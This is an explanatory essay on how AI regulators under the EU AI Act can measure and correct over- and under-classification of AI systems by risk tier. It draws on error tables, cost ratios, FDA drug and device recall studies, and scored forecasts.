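# How AI oversight bodies can detect and correct their own risk classification errors

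## Who sorts AI systems by risk, and the two ways the sorting goes wrong

Risk classification sorts AI systems into categories, called risk tiers, by the harm they could do, so that stricter rules apply to the more dangerous ones. There may be no requirements for a spam filter, while software that ranks job applicants may need documented testing, a plan for human supervision and an entry in an official register before its maker can sell it. Regulators sorted medical devices and banks in much the same way long before they turned to AI.

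Oversight bodies are the public authorities and institutes that assign AI systems to risk tiers or check the assignments that others make. They usually have to judge a system before anyone can see whether it does harm, so they will sometimes impose heavy duties on a harmless system or fail to impose them on a dangerous one. Not all of these errors come to light on their own, so oversight bodies have to look for them.

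The most elaborate set of tiers for AI belongs to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk. The top level covers practices that the Act bans, nine by the Commission's count. They include social scoring, mass scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next and are legal if their makers meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems mainly carry disclosure duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated.

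Most of the obligations for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data and keep technical documentation. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand.

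An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. It is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU safety legislation, such as a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

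Annex III is narrower than its headings suggest. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a proposed reading of the rules, says that only the uses named within each area count. Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that scores a company from its balance sheets is not, even when it also looks at an owner who backs the company's loan.

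A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system stays on the high-risk list even if a human signs off on its output, or if the terms of service forbid high-risk uses that the provider's other material promotes. The European Commission treats foreseeable misuse as separate from the intended purpose, so a provider's low-tier classification can be legally correct even if people use the system in dangerous ways the provider never intended. A customer who formally changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties.

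Article 6(3) of the Act then lets some listed systems out again. Under this filter, the provider itself may declare that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that each child is applying for.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work.
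- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment. Spotting anomalies in a teacher's grading is the standard example.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, as when it finds the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

A system that profiles people stays in the high-risk tier even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks a firm's hiring decisions for inconsistencies. The tool would normally be exempt, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

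Lawmakers use these four conditions as a proxy for whether a system poses a significant risk of harm. The European Commission explains in the draft that nobody assesses that risk separately. A system that meets a condition may leave the high tier even though certain risks remain. The conditions are also exhaustive, so a listed system that is harmless for another reason has to stay. Both kinds of error are therefore possible even when every form is filled in correctly. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A narrow reading should shift the errors toward keeping harmless systems in the high tier rather than letting risky ones out.

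Sometimes a single feature decides the tier. In the Commission's view, software that scans visa files, converts them to text and puts them into fixed folders can pass the filter, but not if it also labels some documents "less useful". A provider could add that label in a routine update, long after it wrote its assessment.

A provider that uses the filter must document what the system is for, why it falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to authorities on request. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that Parliament and Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, kept it in simplified form after the EU's data protection authorities objected. Keeping it is important for finding errors later, because the database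 will be the one official list of systems that are close to the high-risk line by their providers' own account. But a provider that concludes its system falls outside Annex III altogether has nothing to register under the filter and no assessment to show.

The Act puts general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, in a separate class and sorts them by capability, because they have too many uses to sort by a list of uses. The stricter class is for models with systemic risk, which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act also presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The capability standard rises as the best models improve, but the computing threshold does not change automatically. The Commission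 alone supervises general-purpose models.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

Providers do not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. These were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published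 only one standard, on quality management.

The classification guidelines are late too. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of 5 December 2026, the May draft was still the current text. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The correct classification in a borderline case may therefore remain unsettled until someone litigates it.

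Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the duties will apply to a system already in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly, with separate rules for public authorities. So in 2028 an authority may find a dangerous system that carries no duties although nobody misclassified it. If the authority counts such cases as classification errors, it will blame the classification rules for a gap created by the exemption for older systems.

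Critics think the postponement did not fix the real problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic. This is partly a complaint about how heavy the duties are rather than who has to meet them. But the two are linked, because the heavier the duties are, the more systems in the high-risk tier will not be risky enough to justify them.

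### Three parties classify, and each can be wrong

The legislator classifies AI systems by category. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the tiers to an abstract, general assessment that lawmakers and the Commission made from the top down. When they draw a category badly, the mistake affects every system in it, however careful its provider.

The 2026 amendments corrected one such mistake in each direction. The European Parliament and Council conceded that the original definition of a "safety component" was unclear enough to extend the high-risk tier "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The definition now excludes AI functions that merely assist users, improve performance or add convenience, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. In the other direction, the 2024 Act did not explicitly ban "nudification" apps, which turn photographs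 of real people into sexual images without their consent. The amended Act bans them from 2 December 2026.

Providers classify their own products. A high-risk label costs money, so a provider has a reason to find that one of the filter conditions applies. The European Commission's draft lists several safeguards against this. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules, can evaluate a system's classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk requirements, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them. These safeguards all address systems classified too low. The draft describes no procedure for an authority to tell a provider that it has taken on unnecessary duties, though a provider in doubt may ask. A nervous company will probably choose the high-risk label when unsure, and nobody will correct it. Honest mistakes are also likely.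 *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who apply the rules, calls classification "far from straightforward".

The authority classifies systems by checking companies' self-assessments. It can err by accepting a bad self-assessment or by putting a harmless system in too high a risk class. I expect its most common error will be failing to review a case at all. In the EU, this role belongs mainly to national authorities, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, takes over for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

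A classification can be lawful and still be wrong about the risk. Suppose a provider correctly finds that its product is not on the Annex III list and sells it without any high-risk duties, and the product then does serious harm. Neither the provider nor the authority made a legal error, but the product was in the wrong risk category. An authority that audits only for compliance will never record this case, though it may be the kind that most needs correcting, since every similar product is misclassified in the same way.

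Other countries divide the work differently. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It does not assign legal risk tiers, but its findings inform the judgments of ministers and the companies that build the models. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration sorts medical devices, including AI software with a medical purpose, into three classes by risk.

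### Two errors that come to light differently

Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 AI systems, each classified into one of two tiers, high or low. Over-classification means placing a system in the high tier although its risk does not warrant the high-tier duties. The tool that sorts school applications by grade would be over-classified if its provider treated it as high-risk simply because it relates to admissions. Under-classification means placing a system in the low tier although its risk warrants the high-tier duties. An example would be a tool that ranks job applicants, which its provider has declared to be mere preparation for the recruiter's decision. If recruiters in fact rely mainly on the scores, the draft guidelines put the tool in the high tier, as Mayer Brown notes.

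If the ranking tool turns out to reject qualified people over fifty, an applicant may complain or a journalist may send in matched CVs. The authority can then pull the file and see who classified the tool and on what grounds. An error in classifying the school tool prompts no such complaint. Its provider pays for documentation and testing and passes the cost on, or gives up on the product. Some schools go on sorting by hand, and nobody reports this to the authority. A clean record in the high tier does not prove that the tool was classified too high, because the duties themselves may have prevented the harm.

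Many under-classified systems cause harm that never makes the news because nobody can trace it to the system. A rejected applicant, for example, seldom learns that software did the ranking. Companies do complain about over-classification, since they pay for it. But a company will say its duties are excessive whether or not they are, so an authority cannot simply count complaints.

The two repairs of 2026 fit this pattern. Before the ban on nudification apps took effect, Paul, Weiss reports, the Commission and three British and Irish regulators had opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexual images, such as those from the Grok tool on the social network X. Lawmakers could point to victims and a specific product. They based the change to "safety component" on the wording of the definition, and the recital that explains the change mentions no product that had carried a needless burden.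 An authority that waits for events to reveal its errors will learn mostly about systems that should move up a tier, so its high tier will tend to grow over the years whether or not the risk does.

### Why the evidence comes from other fields

The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so no authority has a record of classification errors under them. Three older kinds of oversight do have records, and in each the overseers have had to face their mistakes in public.

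Drug agencies decide whether to approve a medicine before it reaches the market, then collect reports of what it does to patients. They have argued for decades over both errors, approving a harmful drug and holding back a useful one. Agencies that regulate medical devices are a closer comparison for AI oversight bodies, because they sort devices into risk tiers and have moved whole groups from one tier to another. The comparison is weakest on stability, because a provider can change an AI system overnight, while a drug is the same molecule five years after its trial.

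Bank supervisors rate the soundness of each bank on a fixed scale, and later they see which banks fail. After some large failures, they have published inquiries into their own conduct, which few regulators do. However, harm from an AI system often has no clear date and is open to dispute, unlike a bank failure.

Someone classifying a new AI system is in roughly the same position as an intelligence service, which has to judge things it cannot test on thin evidence. Some intelligence services have attached probabilities to their forecasts and scored them against events, which works because each event either happens by a certain date or does not. A classification such as "high-risk" can be scored this way only if the person classifying the system also writes down what they expect to happen and by when.

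## How to count classification errors

To correct its classification errors, an oversight body has to know how many systems it rates too high and how many too low. Complaints and scandals mostly reveal one kind of error, so they cannot provide both counts. Statisticians have a standard method for counting errors in yes-or-no judgments. Doctors use it for screening tests, and it works just as well for two risk tiers.

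### The four-cell table

The method compares each system's assigned tier with its true risk. We call a system dangerous if its risk warrants the high-tier duties and harmless if it does not, though a harmless system may still cause minor trouble. Every system then falls into one of four cells.

Suppose an authority has put 200 of its 1,000 systems in the high tier and 800 in the low tier. Unknown to the authority, 60 of the systems are dangerous, 45 in the high tier and 15 in the low tier.

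| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 45 (caught) | 155 (over-classified) | 200 |
| Low tier | 15 (under-classified, or missed) | 785 (rightly left alone) | 800 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems that the authority put in the high tier. Here it is 45 out of 60, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless systems that it left in the low tier, 785 out of 940, or 83.5%.
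- The share of the high tier that is wrongly placed is 155 out of 200, or 77.5%.
- The share of the low tier that is wrongly placed is 15 out of 800, or 1.9%.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well the authority tells dangerous systems from harmless ones. The share of misplaced systems in each tier is the chance that an inspector who pulls a file at random from that tier will find a misclassified system. A minister could truthfully say that this authority catches three quarters of the dangerous systems, and an industry group would also be right that more than three quarters of the companies' paperwork is unnecessary.

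The industry group's figure reflects the base rate, the share of all systems that are dangerous, more than careless work. Only 6% of the systems are dangerous. If the authority raised both its sensitivity and its specificity to 90%, it would catch 54 dangerous systems but still put 94 harmless ones in the high tier, so about 64% of that tier would be harmless. If 300 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous and the authority's sensitivity and specificity stayed at their present levels, only 34% of the high tier would be harmless.

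Overall accuracy is a poor summary for the same reason. The authority has placed 830 systems (83%) correctly, but it could reach 94% by putting every system in the low tier and missing all those that belong in a higher one.

A real authority knows the row totals, 200 and 800, but not the column totals. It has to estimate the share of each tier that is wrongly placed, and can then calculate the other figures. In the high tier, it faces the selective labels problem, because nobody can observe what those systems would have done without the duties. In the low tier, small errors in the estimate matter a lot because the tier is so large. If 1% of the low tier were dangerous instead of 1.9%, the authority would have missed 8 systems, and its sensitivity would be 85%. At 3%, it would have missed 24, and its sensitivity would be 65%. The authority therefore needs a fairly large sample of the low tier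 to estimate well what share of dangerous systems it catches.

An authority that counts only the misses it knows about will overstate its sensitivity. If 5 of the 15 misses have caused a known incident, it would calculate 45 out of 50 and report 90%.

### What a miss costs

Suppose a stricter rule would move 100 more systems into the high tier, five of them dangerous and 95 harmless. Sensitivity would rise from 75% to 83%, but the harmless share of the high tier would also rise, from 77.5% to 83%. Neither figure shows whether the rule is an improvement.

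Which rule is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with an over-classification. The stricter rule avoids 5 misses but adds 95 over-classifications, or 19 for each miss avoided, so it is better only if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as an over-classification. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the current rule's weighted total is 15 × 10 + 155 = 305 and the stricter rule's is 10 × 10 + 250 = 350, so the current rule is better. If a miss is 30 times as bad, the totals are 605 and 550, so the stricter rule is better.

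The same arithmetic covers the extreme options of putting every system in one tier.

| Rule | Missed | Over-classified | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the low tier | 60 | 0 | fewer than 3.4 over-classifications |
| Current rule | 15 | 155 | 3.4 to 19 |
| Stricter rule | 10 | 250 | 19 to 69 |
| Everything in the high tier | 0 | 940 | more than 69 |

An authority that keeps the current rule and rejects the stricter one is implicitly treating a miss as between 3.4 and 19 times as bad as an over-classification. It is better to discuss this ratio openly. On these figures, someone who believes a miss is 100 times as bad should want every system in the high tier, unless the authority can find a better way to tell the systems apart.

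In general, as in the table, moving a group of systems up a tier is worthwhile when the cost ratio multiplied by the odds that a system in the group is dangerous is greater than one. The odds in the example are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, so the break-even ratio is 19. It would be 24 if 4 of the 100 systems were dangerous, and just under 16 if 6 were. An authority therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the share of borderline systems that are dangerous, as well as a view on costs.

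*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to releasing AI models, counting an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. In its example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and an acceptable model fails tests half as often as an unsafe one. The regulator would need 915 clean test results in a row if an unsafe model fails one test in 100, and 92,097 if it fails one in 10,000.

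The calculation treats all misses alike, although missing a system that controls a dam could do far more harm than missing a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. It also assumes that the high-tier duties prevent all of the harm. If they prevent only half, moving a dangerous system into the high tier does half as much good and the break-even ratio doubles to 38, so an authority with weak duties has less reason to extend them to more systems.

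Moving the classification threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, but better evidence can reduce both. Suppose the authority could review each of the 100 borderline systems at a tenth of the cost of an over-classification and reliably identify the 5 dangerous ones. The reviews would cost as much as 10 over-classifications and prevent 5 misses, so they would be worthwhile if a miss were more than twice as bad as an over-classification. Classifying all 100 systems as high-risk without review would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 19 times as bad. No review is perfectly reliable, but the gap between these ratios is large enough that imperfect reviews could still be worthwhile.

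### The same calculation in drug approval

Drug regulation offers data on the same trade-off. By convention, a clinical trial for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must give an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) concluded in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* that this threshold is too strict for some diseases and too loose for others.

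Montazerhodjat and Lo set out the method in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), the working-paper version of the study. They measured the harm from two errors, rejecting a good drug and approving a useless one, in terms of health rather than money. Rejecting a drug that works leaves patients with their disease, so the harm is the severity of that disease. To calculate severity, they used US figures for 2010, added the number of deaths from a disease to the years people lived with disability because of it, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Severity ranges from 0 to 1.

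Approving a drug that does not work exposes patients to side effects without any benefit. The same formula gave a severity of 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment in general. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer, which has a severity of 0.71, is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, which has a severity of 0.05, rejecting a good drug is slightly less bad than approving a useless one.

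The authors then assumed an even chance that a new drug works, and calculated the trial size and threshold that would minimize total expected harm. That total included harm from the trial itself, both to patients who take a useless drug in it and to everyone who waits for a good drug while it runs.

| Disease | Severity | Best threshold (chance of approving a useless drug) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
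| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The best threshold was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases studied. The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the main finding still holds.

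The exact numbers are less reliable than the ordering. Montazerhodjat and Lo used the same value, 0.07, for the side effects of every drug. Their results also depend heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. When they raised it from 50% to 60% for pancreatic cancer, the best threshold rose from 27.9% to 51.2%, which would have the FDA approve about half of the useless drugs. In their formula, as in the rule for AI systems, the cost ratio and the odds count only as a product, so an error in one matters as much as an error in the other. The 2.5% threshold is also less rigid in practice. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that the FDA gives most applicants the same guidance on trials whatever the disease, but often approves drugs whose testing fell short of it.

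For AI, the most useful part of the drug study is its reasoning about severity. The harm from over-classification includes whatever people lose when a useful system arrives late or never arrives. That loss is greater for a tool that reads chest scans in a region without radiologists than for one more program that ranks job applicants in a crowded market, because people without the scan tool, like patients without the pancreatic cancer drug, have only bad alternatives. Using one ratio to weigh the two kinds of error in every area on a high-risk list would therefore probably be too strict in some areas and too lax in others. AI authorities have nothing like the study's burden-of-disease figures, so they would have to rely on judgment to set the ratios.

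Montazerhodjat and Lo suggested that the FDA set up a board of patients, possibly with doctors, caregivers and drug companies as well, to estimate how much harm each type of error does. The board would only advise, and FDA officials would still make the decisions, so that no one party could manipulate the estimates. An AI authority could copy this with job applicants, benefit claimants and software companies on its board. The members would certainly disagree about the ratio of the two harms, but that is the right question for them to debate.

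### Why denominators matter

The cost calculation depends on accurate counts, and medical devices show how badly counts can mislead. The FDA's device classes rise in risk from class I (tongue depressors) through class II (powered wheelchairs) to class III (pacemakers). Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. High-risk devices are supposed to go through premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial.

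Dubin, Simon and colleagues compared the devices that took each route between 2008 and 2017 and followed them to the end of 2019 (*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, 2021).

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Subject to the most serious kind of recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
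| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

The moderate-risk route supplied about 97% of the recalled devices but also 99% of all the devices, so its share of recalls alone does not show that the FDA was letting dangerous products onto the market. The hazard of recall, meaning the rate of first recalls among devices not yet recalled, was 2.7 times as high for devices from the high-risk route as for those from the moderate-risk route. For the most serious recalls, it was 7.3 times as high.

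Earlier researchers had concluded the opposite, some of them by counting recalls without counting devices. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* reports that Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 80 of them (71%) involved devices cleared through the 510(k) route. But a route that handles nearly all devices can account for most recalls even if its devices are safer than those from other routes.

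Others had a denominator, but probably the wrong one. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA Approval Process* cites a study by Day and colleagues of the 20 companies responsible for most recalls. Those companies had 8,202 devices from the 510(k) route and 7,789 from premarket approval. Recalls came to 17.8% of the 510(k) total and 1.6% of the premarket approval total, and Day and colleagues reported that 510(k) devices were recalled 11.5 times as often.

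Dubin and colleagues found only 31 original premarket approvals a year, across all companies. They suspect that the earlier totals included supplements, which are applications to change the label, design or use of an approved device. The FDA logs any recall under the original device's number, so counting supplements as devices adds thousands to the denominator without changing the numerator. If each of the 310 original devices had 24 supplements, the total would be 7,750, and the 84 recalled devices would be 1.1% of it instead of 27%.

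Earlier studies also did not account for how long each device had been on sale, and some counted a device more than once if it had several recalls. Nearly a third of the recalled devices had more than one recall.

An AI authority will face a worse version of the supplement problem, because providers update their systems constantly. If it counts every version as a new system, its error rates will shrink toward zero without any change in its judgment, but if it counts only the original, it will blame the first classification for harm that a later update caused. Dubin and colleagues concede that a device can change so much through supplements that it is essentially a different one. An authority should probably count each system once and record separately whether an update changed its risk.

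The higher recall rate in the high tier may partly reflect closer attention. Devices with premarket approval are more often subject to follow-up studies, which find defects that would go unnoticed in other devices. The same bias will affect high-tier AI systems once their providers have to monitor them and report incidents. A raw comparison of incidents per system would then make the high tier look more dangerous than it is, and the low tier safer.

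Devices from the high-risk route were much more likely to have a serious recall than those from the moderate-risk route, which supports inspecting the high-risk route first. But 216 devices with serious recalls came through the moderate-risk route and 16 through the high-risk route, which supports inspecting the moderate-risk route too. An authority that inspects only its riskiest tier may never look at most of its serious cases.

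Device classes and recall classes are numbered in opposite directions, which can confuse anyone who uses these data. Class III is the highest-risk class for devices but the least serious for recalls, so a class I recall, the most serious kind, can involve a class III device such as a pacemaker.

The approval route does not always match the class either. Of the 80 devices in Zuckerman's count that had come through 510(k), 13 were class III and should have faced the stricter process. The same review cites a US government audit which found that the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through 510(k) from 2003 to 2007. The auditors said these devices needed either a different class or the stricter process. An AI authority should therefore record the tier a system received separately from the duties its provider carried out. Otherwise it may count an enforcement failure as a classification error.

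Averages also hide differences between fields. Dubin and colleagues found that makers had recalled 16.1% of radiology devices but only 2.6% of physical medicine devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* gives a recall rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, against 11.4% for all other 510(k) devices. An AI authority will learn more from a separate table for each area, such as hiring, credit or policing, than from a single error rate, though each cell will contain fewer cases and the estimates will be rougher.

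### What to settle before counting

The four-cell table needs a definition of "dangerous", and recalls show that a convenient measure can be a poor guide to harm. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant had only a class II recall, yet Dubin and colleagues judge that it did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared in the same year and that had a class I recall. Bayer withdrew its Essure sterilization device from the market without a formal recall, so a study of recalls would not count it. Reported incidents will have similar gaps for AI.

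The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* shows that the method of combination can change a system's tier. Multiplying probability by severity makes a rare catastrophe look minor. An authority that first identifies the systems capable of severe harm and then assesses probability gets a different list from one that starts with probability. The paper argues that the Act implies the severity-first order. Harm to a right such as free expression is hard to express in money, so the paper suggests ranking harms against each other instead. A ranking may be enough for an authority with two tiers, if the authority also decides where the high tier begins.

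A provider can make the same product look safe or dangerous by choosing whether to measure risk per conversation or per year. If a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of a million, the risk per conversation is tiny. But with ten million conversations a year, it gives such advice about ten times a year, and the chance of at least one such conversation in a year is nearly 100%.

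The length of follow-up matters as much. Some devices in the recall study had been on sale for twelve years and others for only two, so Dubin and colleagues used a method that accounts for time on the market. An AI authority could count the harm each system causes in its first two years of service, using the same period for both tiers. A longer period would catch slower harms, but the results would come later and might describe a product that no longer exists.

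**Who judges the errors?** Providers know their systems best, but a provider that assigns zero probability to harm it has never observed has a reason to collect as little data as possible. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* calls this kind of maneuver "risk hacking" and warns that it would lead to under-classification.

Honest providers also struggle to classify their systems. In *Self-Service or Not?*, 78 employees of a large company used a web tool to classify AI systems under the Act. Of the 67 who worked without an observer, 21 reported difficulty with some questions. Of the smaller group who worked with researchers present, only half felt confident using the tool on their own. Some reached the wrong tier because they considered how people might misuse a system when the question was about its intended use. The study measured confidence rather than accuracy, so the true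 error rate could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

The authority's own staff are not neutral either, since a reviewer who classified a system will tend to agree with that decision a year later. Outside reviewers avoid this bias, but they also make mistakes, and in a large tier even a low error rate can distort the count. Suppose outsiders recheck all 800 low-tier systems in the example, recognize every dangerous one, and wrongly call 2% of the harmless ones dangerous. They will report 31 under-classified systems instead of 15. The authority would conclude that it misses twice as many as it does, and it might adopt the stricter rule because of its reviewers' errors. To guard against this, it can have two people judge each system separately, without telling them its tier, and have a third judge only the systems on which they disagree.

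## Recording a prediction with each classification

Anyone who reviews a classification years later already knows how things turned out. The warning signs will look obvious if a hiring tool proved to discriminate, and absent if nothing happened. An authority can guard against this by having whoever classifies a system write a prediction record on the day of the decision. The record is a dated, checkable forecast with a probability, which the authority scores when the forecast period ends.

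An oversight body needs to record more than the risk tier to check its classifications. A system classified as low risk can still cause harm, so a scandal involving one does not prove the label wrong.

### What the classifier writes down

Suppose the authority accepts a provider's claim that its tool for ranking job applicants belongs in the low tier. The classifier's record might look like this:

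| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A court, an equality body or the authority publishes a finding that the tool disadvantaged applicants because of age, sex or ethnic origin |
| Period | 1 March 2028 to 28 February 2029 |
| Probability | 3%, with the tool in the low tier |
| Reasons | Recruiters are supposed to read every application. The provider tested for differences by sex but not by age. |
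| What would change the judgment | Logs showing that recruiters almost never depart from the ranking would raise the figure to about 15% |

The event is the hardest field to fill in. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, recommend events that pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could say whether the event happened without asking what the forecaster meant. "The tool may lead to unfair outcomes" fails this test.

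Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, show how to turn a vague forecast into one that can be checked. In an invented example, an intelligence report warns that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence". They turn this into a question about whether fighting between two named groups will kill at least 100 people within one week, with at least ten dead on each side, before a given date. They also name in advance the news sources that will determine the answer. An AI authority could name a court register or an incident database instead.

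The record also has to specify whether the harm or the official finding must fall within the period. The date of a finding is easier to establish, but if courts take three years to reach one, a discriminatory tool will count as harmless under a one-year forecast.

The last two fields make the record useful before the period ends. If the logs arrive in June and show that recruiters follow the ranking almost every time, the authority knows that its classifier would now put the risk five times as high. The reasons also help to distinguish lucky predictions from well-judged ones, since an incident may have a cause the classifier never considered.

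A colleague or manager should be able to challenge the forecast before the decision is final, but nobody should overwrite it afterward. A classifier who learns something new can add a second dated forecast below the first, and the authority can score both. Revisions are worth encouraging because, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), people who updated their forecasts more often in a large forecasting tournament were more accurate.

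Someone outside the classification team should decide whether the predicted event happened, without seeing the probability assigned to it. It makes sense to wait a few months after the prediction period ends, because incident reports arrive late.

The person who classifies a system should see their own scores along with the outcomes, so they can learn, for example, that the risks they rate at 3% happen 10% of the time. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not, and holding people responsible for getting the answer right improved their accuracy. An authority could therefore let managers see individual scores and publish only the pooled ones. A public ranking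 of named officials would give them a strong reason to make predictions about events that never happen.

### Scoring twenty forecasts

Suppose a classifier gives each of twenty systems a 10% chance of a serious incident within a year, and two of them have one. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. A perfect score is 0. Each of the two systems with an incident adds 0.9² = 0.81, and each of the other 18 adds 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 1.80, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.09.

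A colleague who gave every system a 0% chance would score 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10. The two scores differ by only 0.01, even though the first classifier got the rate exactly right and the colleague ruled out something that happened twice.

The score combines two skills. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so a calibrated classifier's 10% risks come true about one time in ten. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the systems that go on to have incidents. The Brier score splits into parts that measure them:

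Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance is the share of systems with incidents multiplied by the share without, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. It is the same for everyone who forecasts the same systems, and it equals the score a classifier would get by giving every system the correct average rate.

| Forecasts for the twenty systems | Variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
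|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0% for all | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 40% for five systems, including the two with incidents, and 0% for the rest | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 |

The classifier who said 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell an inspector which of the twenty files to open. The classifier in the last row can narrow the search to five files. An oversight body sorts systems into tiers, so discrimination is the skill it needs most, and a good overall score doesn't show whether its staff have it.

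### When incidents are rare

Luck can easily hide the difference between good and bad classifiers. Suppose each of the twenty systems has a 10% chance of an incident, independently of the others. In 12% of years there are no incidents, and a classifier who always predicts 0% gets a perfect score. In another 27% of years there is exactly one, and that classifier ties with one who always predicts 10%, both scoring 0.05. So in about two years out of five, predicting 0% scores at least as well as predicting the true rate.

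Rarer events make it harder to tell an accurate classifier from one who always says 0%. If the true chance is 1%, the twenty systems will have no incident in 82% of years. Pooling cases helps because, with 200 forecasts at a true 10%, the chance that the classifier who always says 0% will match or beat the accurate one falls below 1%. At a true 1%, reaching about the same level takes 2,000 forecasts, or two years of yearly forecasts for every system in the 1,000-system example. Even this shows only that the classifiers forecast better than someone who ignores risk.

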